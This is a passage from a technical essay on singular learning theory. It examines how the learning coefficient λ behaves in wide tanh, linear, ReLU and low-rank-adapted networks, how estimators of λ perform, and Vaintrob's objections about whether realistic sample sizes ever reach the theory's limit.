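When $H$ is a perfect square, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is exactly $\sqrt H/2$, so quadrupling the width only doubles it. A network with $H=10{,}000$ units has 20,000 parameters and $\lambda=50$, whereas a regular model with the same number of parameters would have $\lambda=10{,}000$.

The square root comes from the Taylor series of the activation, $\tanh z=z-\frac13z^3+\frac2{15}z^5-\cdots$. Near $b=0$, the coefficient of $x^{2j-1}$ in the output is a constant times

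$$S_j=\sum_h a_hb_h^{2j-1}.$$

The output is zero only if every $S_j$ is zero, and $n$ examples can detect an $S_j$ larger than about $1/\sqrt n$.

Suppose all the input weights $b_h$ lie within $n^{-t}$ of zero, for some small $t>0$. This has prior probability of about $n^{-tH}$, which adds $tH\log n$ to the free energy, but $S_j$ shrinks to about $n^{-(2j-1)t}$. Once $(2j-1)t$ reaches $\frac12$, $S_j$ is too small to detect from the data, so the high-order terms impose no constraint.

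Each of the first $k$ terms is still detectable and constrains one combination of the output weights $a_h$. Reducing $S_j$ from $n^{-(2j-1)t}$ to $n^{-1/2}$ adds $\big(\frac12-(2j-1)t\big)\log n$. Since the first $k$ odd numbers sum to $k^2$, the total coefficient of $\log n$ is

$$Ht+\frac k2-k^2t .$$

The number of detectable terms is about $1/(4t)$, so the total becomes $Ht+1/(16t)$. It is smallest at $t=1/(4\sqrt H)$, where it equals $\sqrt H/2$. Half of this comes from shrinking the input weights and half from constraining the output weights. With 10,000 units, the data constrain only 100 combinations of output weights. However, $t$ is then $1/400$, and $n^{-1/400}$ is still 0.97 for a million examples, so this value of λ applies only to enormous samples.

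### Counting monomials

With several inputs, each degree has many monomials instead of one. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, bounds λ for any numbers of inputs and outputs and for many smooth activations, and explains the bound as a shopping problem. For a network with $d$ inputs, $c$ outputs and a zero target, the rules are:

- Each item is a monomial in the inputs paired with one output, and its price is the degree of the monomial.
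- Only degrees that appear in the activation's Taylor series are for sale.
- The budget is $Hd$, the number of input weights.
- The buyer takes the cheapest items first and can buy at most $Hc$ of them, the number of output weights.

For a network with one input and one output, 2λ is at most the number of terms in the activation's Taylor series, counted from the lowest degree, whose degrees add up to the number of hidden units. The last term can count as a fraction. With 10,000 tanh units, the degrees are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first 100 add up to exactly 10,000, so $2\lambda\le100$, in agreement with the exact formula. The activation $e^x-1$ has terms of every degree, so about 141 terms fit within the same total, and λ rises to about 70.

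Applying the rule to tanh networks with 10,000 hidden units and equal numbers of inputs and outputs gives:

| Inputs and outputs | $p/2$ | λ with a fixed first layer | Bound on λ, all weights trained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 393 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,480 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 170,000 |

Adding inputs and outputs narrows the gap between the learning coefficient and $p/2$ from a factor of 200 to a factor of 6. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, there are 10,000 items of degree one, and the remaining capacity allows 330,000 items of degree three.

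The zero function is also the most favorable target. If the true function needs $H^*$ hidden units, Kurumadani's bound is half the number of weights in those units, $\frac12H^*(d+c)$, plus the zero-function bound for the remaining $H-H^*$ units. With one input, one output and $H=10{,}000$, the bound rises from 50 for the zero function to about 150 for a target with 100 tanh units. When there are only a few redundant units, letting them duplicate a true unit gives a smaller bound than setting their weights to zero.

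### Watanabe's bound for general sizes

Watanabe derives a formula for how λ grows with width. In the notation above, when $H$ is much larger than $d$ and $c$,

$$\lambda\le\frac d2\Big(\frac2{(d-1)!}\Big)^{1/(d+1)}H^{d/(d+1)}\,c^{1/(d+1)} .$$

The exponent of $H$ in the bound is $\frac12$ when the input has one dimension, $\frac23$ when it has two and $\frac{100}{101}$ when it has 100. The bound therefore grows as the square root of the width only for one-dimensional inputs, and it is almost proportional to the width for high-dimensional inputs.

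Watanabe's example has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. The paper gives an excess loss of about $500{,}000/n$ when the first layer is fixed and at most about $13{,}737/n$ when all weights are trained. The second number comes from the formula above, which holds only in the limit of large $H$, where the network is wide enough for monomials of many different degrees to matter. But 100 inputs have 171,700 monomials of degree three, far more than the 10,000 hidden units. Without taking the limit, the bound from which Watanabe derives the formula is 170,000, the same as Kurumadani's rule gives. The true λ could be lower, but the proof does not establish 13,737 at this width.

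Training the first layer still lowers λ by a factor of at least 2.9 in this example. With a single output, the bound can show no reduction. For ten inputs, one output and 10,000 units, the shopping rule reaches its limit on output weights and gives a bound of 5,000, which is exactly the value of λ for a fixed first layer.

### Fixed and trained features

A network with a fixed random first layer is a linear regression on $H$ features, with $Hc$ output weights to learn. This model is regular, so $\lambda=Hc/2$. Watanabe compares it with the fully trained network to show that the two remain different at large width, even though some infinite-width theories treat a network as a fixed kernel. The target is the zero function, which both models can represent exactly, so the comparison isolates the effect of redundant weights.

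The evidence of the fully trained network is the average of the fixed-feature evidence over all random first layers. Because minus the logarithm is convex, the trained network's free energy is at most the average free energy with a fixed first layer, for every $n$, width and target. This bound does not give the size of the difference, and the expected prediction errors follow the same order only if the difference does not shrink as $n$ grows.

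The values $Hc/(2n)$ and $\lambda/n$ need much more data. Watanabe states the theorem for $H$ much larger than the numbers of inputs and outputs and much smaller than $n$, with an error term $o(1/n)$. The proof lets $n$ go to infinity for a given network and does not bound how the error term depends on $H$. For fixed features, the leading calculation gives an excess loss of

$$\frac c{2n}\Big(H-\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E\,\frac1{1+n\nu_h}\Big),$$

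where $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_H$ are the eigenvalues of the features' second-moment matrix. The sum is negligible only when $n$ is far above the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue. Ten thousand tanh curves on an interval are very nearly linearly dependent, so the smallest eigenvalue is tiny, and $n\gg H$ is not enough. The same difficulty affects the trained network, because its $\lambda/n$ comes from the fixed-size expansion.

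### Width and depth in linear networks

In linear networks, λ stops growing at a finite width. With one hidden layer of width $H$, $d$ inputs, $c$ outputs and a true map of rank $r$, Aoyagi and Watanabe's 2005 result is

$$\lambda=\frac12\min_{0\le s\le\min(d,H)-r}\Big[r(c+d-r)+s(c-r)+(d-r-s)(H-r-s)\Big].$$

For a zero map with $d=c$ and even $H$, λ equals $\frac{Hd}2-\frac{H^2}8$ up to $H=2d$ and then stays at $\frac{d^2}2$. With 100 inputs and outputs, λ is 3,750 at width 100 and 5,000 at width 200 or more. A tanh network with 10,000 units can have a much larger λ because of its nonlinear terms. Its bound is 170,000, of which the linear monomials account for 5,000 and the cubic ones for 165,000.

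The linear formula also shows that Kurumadani's bound is not always tight. When $H=d=c$ and the true map is zero, the bound is $d^2/2$, but the learning coefficient is $3d^2/8$ for even $d$.

Adding layers can lower λ further. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the formula for any number of linear layers with any widths. If every layer has width 100 and the true map is zero, the values are:

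| Weight matrices | $p/2$ | λ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 2,525 |

With 100 or more matrices, λ stays at 2,525. In the deepest network in the table, λ is about 1/200 of $p/2$. Lau and colleagues calculated λ for many linear networks with random widths and between 2 and 800 hidden layers, and also found that it falls with depth. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) finds that λ can also decrease with depth in two-parameter polynomial networks that reuse their weights.

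The decrease depends on the true map. If that map has rank 100, the network has no spare rank, and λ is 5,000 at every depth. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) points out that Aoyagi's theorem assumes the true function is linear and the network can represent it exactly. Adding biases to every layer raises λ by half the number of outputs.

### Oversized ReLU networks

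Watanabe's theorem does not apply directly to ReLU networks, because the ReLU function has a corner at zero. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, therefore prove an upper bound on the average free energy without it. Suppose a smaller ReLU network generated the labels, with Gaussian noise, and the inputs are bounded or nonnegative. Then

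$$\mathbb E[F_n]\le nS+\frac{p^*}2\log n+C,$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the labels given the inputs and $p^*$ is the number of parameters in the smaller network. The coefficient of $\log n$ does not depend on how many layers or units the larger network has. If a network with 1,000 parameters generated the data, the coefficient is 500, even if the trained network has a billion parameters.

The proof constructs a region of parameter space where the large network imitates the small one:

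1. One part of the large network copies the small network, with each weight within $1/\sqrt n$ of its true value. This contributes $\frac12\log n$ per weight.
2. In later hidden layers, redundant units have only negative incoming weights and biases. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so these units always output zero, and their outgoing weights can take any value.
3. In redundant layers, the units that carry the signal have positive biases and weights close to the identity matrix. They stay in the linear part of the ReLU function, and the output layer undoes the change that they make.

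Large inputs can switch on a redundant unit in the first hidden layer even if its bias is negative. If the inputs are unbounded, the unit's outgoing weights to the copied part must therefore be small. This adds a term to the learning coefficient proportional to the number of redundant first-layer units.

The constant $C$ does not depend on $n$, but it includes the prior probability of the conditions that the proof places on the redundant weights. Suppose a later hidden layer has 1,000 redundant units, each with 1,000 incoming weights and a bias, and the prior is symmetric around zero. The proof requires all 1,001,000 weights and biases to be negative, which has probability $2^{-1{,}001{,}000}$ and adds about 694,000 nats to the bound. For a true network with 1,000 parameters and a million examples, the leading term is only 6,908 nats. The actual free energy can be far lower than the bound,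 because other regions of parameter space may fit equally well and have a higher prior probability, but this proof does not establish that.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large networks, freezes a pretrained weight matrix and learns an update $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. A linear network with $r$ hidden units has the same factorization. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) shows that whether LoRA also has the same λ depends on the frozen network around the update.

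The analysis assumes that the network has a single output that responds linearly to a small update of one layer. The change in output then depends on the update only through a matrix built from the layer's input and the sensitivity of the network's output to that layer. If different low-rank updates $BA$ always produce different outputs, the learning coefficient λ equals its value for a linear network with one hidden layer. If some low-rank changes leave the output the same, λ can be smaller. Let κ be the number of independent first-order changes to $BA$ that do not affect the output. For a true update $BA$ with balanced factors, the local value of λ is at least $\kappa/4$ below the linear-network value.

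In one experiment, Ferry and colleagues pretrained a small ReLU network on upright digits, then adapted one layer at a time to rotated digits. The estimated λ was far below the value for a linear network in every layer, and it decreased from the first layer to the last.

They also adapted single attention projections in RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional layers, using rank 8 and 512 training examples. Each adapter has 12,288 parameters, and the linear-network formula gives $\lambda=6{,}112$, slightly below $p/2=6{,}144$. All the estimates of $\lambda$ were below 256, half the number of examples. Because 512 examples with one output each can determine at most 512 directions in parameter space, the low estimates do not show that the population value of $\lambda$ is small.

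### The leading term and the remainder

Widening the one-input tanh network from 10,000 to 40,000 units raises λ from 50 to 100, which adds 691 nats to the leading term of the free energy, $\lambda\log n$, at a million examples. A small λ makes this term small but does not limit the remainder.

The remainder can grow much more than the leading term as the network widens. In the mean-field network from the previous section that learns $2x$, λ is $\frac12$ at every width, but the constant term grows by about 0.153 nats per neuron. Showing that a wide network has a small free energy therefore requires a bound on the evidence that includes the constant term and its dependence on width.

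## Whether the learning coefficient takes effect at realistic sample sizes

A large constant term does not end the case for the fixed-size theory. One can still argue that the dimension that matters is λ and not $p$. If a network with a billion parameters behaves like a regular model with a few thousand, a million examples may be plenty. The argument needs four premises:

1. λ is much smaller than $n$.
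2. The terms that $\lambda\log n$ leaves out of the free energy scale with λ and not with $p$.
3. Real datasets are large enough for the scale-dependent coefficient $\lambda(n)$ to be close to λ.
4. The estimated coefficient $\hat\lambda$, which researchers get by sampling near a trained network, measures λ.

The argument works in some models, such as a regression with a million weights whose predictions depend on only ten combinations of them. The redundant directions do not affect the free energy, and $\lambda=5$. With $s=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, $\lambda(n)$ is 4.98 and the complexity term is 23 nats, compared with 35 for $\lambda\log n$.

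### Small λ and small remainders

A tanh network with one input and 10,000 units has $\lambda=50$ when it learns the zero function, but with 100 inputs and 100 outputs the best known bound on $\lambda$ is 170,000. The ridge regression with 10,000 features has $\lambda=5{,}000$ but only 1,000 examples.

A small λ can also depend on an exact coincidence. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects that singularity is a measure-zero property of a loss function. If a target is only approximately low-rank, or a network only approximates the ideal solution, the infinite-data limit is usually that of a nonsingular model, apart from small corrections for symmetries of the architecture. In the spiked matrix model, for example, any nonzero signal raises λ from $N/4$ to $N/2$.

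The premise about remainders fails in the mean-field network that learns $2x$, where the constant term grows with width but λ does not. Vaintrob argues more generally that the error at finite $n$ can be exponentially large in the number of parameters. He grants that this is a worst case and that theories often work long before their guarantees apply, so each model has to be checked separately.

### Sampling near a trained network

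The estimator of Lau and colleagues starts from a trained parameter $w^*$ and measures how much the loss rises nearby. It averages over the distribution

$$\rho(w)\propto\exp\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2|w-w^*|^2\Big\}$$

and rescales the rise in training loss:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E_\rho[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the distribution is pulled toward $w^*$. If the loss were the population loss and its volume law held exactly with $m=1$, the average excess loss would be $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and $\hat\lambda$ would equal $\lambda$ at any temperature. Lau and colleagues use $\beta=1/\log n$. Watanabe proved that at this value, with $p$ fixed, the average of $nL_n$ matches the free energy to leading order. With this $\beta$, a million examples have the same weight as about 72,000 would at $\beta=1$.

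Lau and colleagues sample with Langevin dynamics, using small batches of data to estimate the gradient. The localizing term replaces the small ball in the definition of the local learning coefficient. They conjecture that this replacement leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on $\gamma$, but have not proved it.

### Tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the most realistic models whose λ is known. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of them with random depths and widths, reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices, and compared the estimate $\hat\lambda$ with the value from Aoyagi's formula. The last column of the table below gives the number of examples divided by the largest possible number of inputs.

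| Parameters, order of magnitude | Layer widths | $n$ | Networks | Examples per input, at least |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 99 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 | 500 |
| 100 million | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 | 333 |

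The estimates followed the theoretical values at all six sizes, whether $w^*$ was the true parameter or the end point of a training run. In the last row, there are about 100 parameters per example, so $\hat\lambda$ can recover λ even when $p/n$ is large.

But these networks only have to learn a linear map. In the last row, each example has at least 500 outputs, so there are at least 500 million observed numbers for about 100 million parameters. There are also hundreds of examples per input dimension, enough to determine the map. The labels had no noise, and the true map was exactly rank-deficient. These conditions all favor the fixed-size limit.

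For nonlinear networks, there is much less to check estimates of λ against. Furman and Lau compared the minibatch sampler with a standard full-gradient method on a small ReLU network, using 100 to 100,000 examples. The two agreed almost exactly, which shows that the minibatch sampler computes the right average, but that average need not equal λ. They also rescaled adjacent ReLU layers in opposite directions, which leaves the network's function and its λ unchanged, and $\hat\lambda$ stayed constant over eight orders of magnitude. This required setting each layer's step size by hand from the known rescaling. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives additional exact local coefficients and suggests testing the estimator against them.

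*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses $\hat\lambda$ to study the compression of language models and reports several problems with the estimates. They may be systematically biased, and theory does not fully cover the sampler. They also change with temperature, and the one principled setting, $1/\log n$, was too small for stable sampling in the paper's experiments.

Comparing estimates of the learning coefficient λ can still be informative. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Most runs reached zero training loss, so they could not be distinguished by their loss. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimate $\hat\lambda$ and higher test accuracy. Nobody knows the true λ of these networks, so only the relative values have a clear meaning.

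### The estimate in ridge regression

Ridge regression shows what $\hat\lambda$ measures when there are too few examples. Let the noise variance be 1 and let $w^*$ minimize the training loss. The loss is quadratic, so the sampling distribution is Gaussian and centered at $w^*$. If $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ are the nonzero eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, each direction contributes separately:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac\beta2\,\mathbb E_\rho\big|X(w-w^*)\big|^2=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\beta\mu_i}{\beta\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

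At temperature 1, with $\gamma$ equal to the ridge penalty $p/s$, this sum is exactly the effective degrees of freedom. So $\hat\lambda=\mathrm{df}/2$, which is 244 for 10,000 features, 1,000 examples and $s=1$. The true λ is 5,000. Other settings give other values:

| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\hat\lambda$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1/\log n$ | 10,000 | 63 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 244 |
| $1/\log n$ | 1 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 500 |

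$\hat\lambda$ cannot exceed $n/2=500$ at any setting, because only 1,000 directions affect the training loss. With weak localization, the estimate is stable across temperatures but only a tenth of λ, so stability is not evidence that $\hat\lambda$ is close to λ. Getting close takes far more data. At 100,000 examples, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=10{,}000$, the estimate is about 4,500.

The value 244 is still meaningful, since it is half the number of directions that the data determine. The estimates at different temperatures also contain the whole free energy. For any model with a normalized localizing prior,

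$$F_n-nL_n(w^*)=\int_0^1\hat\lambda(\beta)\,\frac{d\beta}\beta .$$

In the ridge example with $\gamma=10{,}000$, the integral is 340 nats, which exactly equals the complexity term. Multiplying a single estimate by $\log n$ gives 1,684 nats instead.

Lau and colleagues describe a related quantity, the learning capacity, as a finite-$n$ version of the learning coefficient. Its inventors found that it levels off at very small and very large $n$, with a sharp transition in between.

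### Learning the zero function

Vaintrob's most detailed objection is about how much data the limit requires. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* uses a case chosen to suit singular learning theory. The case is a network $\sum_h a_h\tanh(b_hx)$ with 128 units, 256 parameters and Gaussian inputs, whose target is the zero function and whose singularity is well understood.

The excess loss is half the sum of the squared coefficients of the output when it is expanded in normalized Hermite polynomials. Vaintrob calls each polynomial a mode. Only odd degrees appear, because tanh is odd. High modes are very weak because tanh is smooth. The poles of tanh nearest the real line are $\pi/2$ away from it, so the squared coefficient of degree $k$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$ when the input weights are at most 1. Vaintrob computed the coefficients by numerical integration, because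 random inputs could not give the required accuracy.

A mode matters only if its squared coefficient exceeds about $1/n$, so $n$ examples can detect degrees up to about $(\log n/\pi)^2$. Half of these are odd, and each detectable mode adds at most $\frac12$ to $\lambda(n)$. Hence, roughly,

$$\lambda(n)\lesssim\frac{(\log n)^2}{4\pi^2},$$

which is 4.8 at a million examples. Vaintrob conjectures that $\hat\lambda$ really does grow in proportion to $(\log n)^2$, so that the free energy grows like $(\log n)^3$ until the limit sets in. A sampling experiment agreed with this, though Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is delicate and the measurement could be flawed.

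Vaintrob took the limit to be $\lambda=64$. Setting all 128 readout weights to zero gives the zero function for any input weights, so $\lambda$ is at most 64, and Vaintrob assumed that the singularity does not lower it further. Reaching 64 would require enough data to detect 128 odd modes, which is about $6\times10^{21}$ examples by the decay rule above.

### What survives the correction

In the comments, Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student working on singular learning theory, pointed out that λ is far below 64. The exact formula from the previous section gives $\lambda=260/46\approx5.65$ for 128 units. Vaintrob accepted the correction, which Watanabe had also sent by email, but said the main objection still stood.

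One can redo the estimate with the right λ. The data now have to detect only about 11 odd modes, which takes roughly two million examples by the same rule:

| Hidden units | Assumed λ | Examples to reach it | Exact λ | Examples to reach it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 64 | $6\times10^{21}$ | 5.65 | $2\times10^6$ |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | $10^{193}$ | 50 | $2\times10^{19}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $10^{1{,}930}$ | 500 | $10^{61}$ |

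These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because the rule ignores constant factors and the modes are hard to separate when the units' curves resemble one another. Even so, the correction reduces the required sample in the essay's own case to a few million examples, an ordinary dataset size, whereas Vaintrob wrote that the singular structure appears only at data sizes "larger than the size of the visible universe". The required sample still grows very fast with width, roughly like $e^{4.4H^{1/4}}$ instead of $e^{4.4H^{1/2}}$, and is impractically large at 10,000 units.

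$\lambda(n)$ can also reach 5.65 without settling there. Until the input weights have shrunk, more modes can become detectable and $\lambda(n)$ can rise above 5.65. In the limit, the typical input weight shrinks like $n^{-1/46}$, so halving it takes $2^{46}$, or about 70 trillion, times as many examples.

At a million examples, the leading term $\lambda\log n$ with the correct λ roughly describes the slope of the free energy but overestimates the total by a factor of three or four. The contributions of the detectable modes add up to about 22 nats, while the leading term is 78 nats with the correct λ and 884 with the assumed one.

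Gerraty also objected to the claim that the required sample must grow exponentially. In some linear and ReLU networks, λ does not depend on the width once the network is wide enough, so neither does the lower bound on $n$ from this kind of argument. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have a much smaller λ. Gerraty's point removes one reason to think those networks need unrealistically large samples, but the remainder can still grow with the width.

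### Power-law singular values

Vaintrob's other counterexamples are modular addition, which relies on the mean-field calculation from an earlier section, and low-rank factorization. In the second, a two-layer linear network learns to reproduce a weight matrix taken from a real network. The $i$-th singular value of such a matrix is roughly proportional to $i^{-a}$, with $a$ between 0.3 and 0.5. Most of the singular values are small, so one might set those below some cutoff to zero and use the λ of the resulting low-rank matrix.

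That works only if the spectrum has a gap. Suppose, for simplicity, that a singular value $s_i$ is detectable from $n$ examples once $ns_i^2$ exceeds 1. With $a=\frac12$, $ns_i^2$ equals $n/i$. At $n=1{,}000$, this is at least 10 for the first 100 singular values and less than 0.1 for those beyond the 10,000th. The 9,900 in between are neither clearly detectable nor clearly undetectable. Collecting ten times as much data shifts this band to smaller singular values and makes it ten times wider.

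Vaintrob reports that the singular prediction fails here even at leading order, giving the wrong power law, but does not show the calculation. The premises are enough to explain the failure. If every singular value is nonzero, the λ of the actual matrix takes effect only once $n$ has passed the scale set by the smallest one, and no truncated matrix's λ applies over a wide range of $n$. The example also depends on how well factorizing a fixed matrix represents real training, which Vaintrob acknowledges is a rough guess.

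### Coarser target distributions

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) defend $\hat\lambda$ against the demand for an exact singularity. They argue that the estimates made in practice belong to a simplified version of the data distribution. They treat the probabilities of continuations given contexts as a linear map and take its singular value decomposition. Each component, or mode, links a pattern in contexts to a pattern in continuations. Dropping the weakest modes leaves what they call the effective true distribution.

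Under assumptions about how little a network's gradients and log probabilities respond to weak modes of the data distribution, the estimated learning coefficient $\hat\lambda$ is provably insensitive to modes below a threshold. At lower temperatures, the estimate can pick up weaker modes. This would explain why researchers get stable estimates at parameters that do not minimize the population loss. A trained language model has not learned every rare pattern in its data, but it may be close to optimal for a coarser distribution that leaves out the weak modes.

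The idea also explains Vaintrob's network. Keeping only the first two odd modes gives the zero function $\lambda=1$, and keeping ten gives $\lambda=5$. Each truncated problem has a proper learning coefficient, and $\lambda(n)$ moves from one to the next as data accumulate. But by the decay rule, the first five modes become detectable at about 23, 230, 1,100, 4,100 and 12,000 examples. These steps are close enough to merge into a smooth curve, and choosing where to truncate amounts to already knowing $\lambda(n)$.

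A coarser target is most useful when strong and weak modes are clearly separated, which they are not in a power-law spectrum. Replacing λ with the coefficient of a coarser problem also does not address the constant term. Replying to a comment about the paper, Vaintrob praised it but said that it still describes the geometry of a loss landscape, with the fine detail of the data cut off, and does not provide the physical theory of many interacting parameters envisioned in the essay.

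### Where the two sides agree

Vaintrob accepts that the free energy of a low-loss region controls Bayesian generalization and that $\hat\lambda$ measures the size of that region at a given tolerance. Vaintrob objects only to calling the result a learning coefficient, because that name refers to the geometry of a singularity. The essay accepts the geometric interpretation for highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks, and for models with around 20 parameters. Singularities may also matter in low-dimensional parts of a larger model, such as the waves in modular addition.

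Chen and Murfet accept that practical estimates of the learning coefficient do not describe the true distribution. Furman and Lau do not claim that their estimates are accurate for nonlinear networks. Lau and colleagues say that the coefficient's role in choosing between solutions is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it extends to gradient descent.

Watanabe argues that singularities still matter in large networks. When the first layer is trained, the posterior can move abruptly between singularities as data accumulate, and Watanabe regards these transitions as characteristic of models that learn features. They cannot occur with a fixed first layer, because the set of functions available to the network never changes. Watanabe may well be right, but the theorem from the previous section requires a width far below $n$, so it cannot show that λ describes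 a network with more parameters than examples.

Watanabe also concludes that the behavior of infinitely wide networks depends on how one takes the limit, and calls for limits that preserve the layered structure. Vaintrob wants a theory that combines mean-field methods with singularities. Physicists can already handle simple cubic and quartic singularities this way, but Vaintrob says there is no general method yet.
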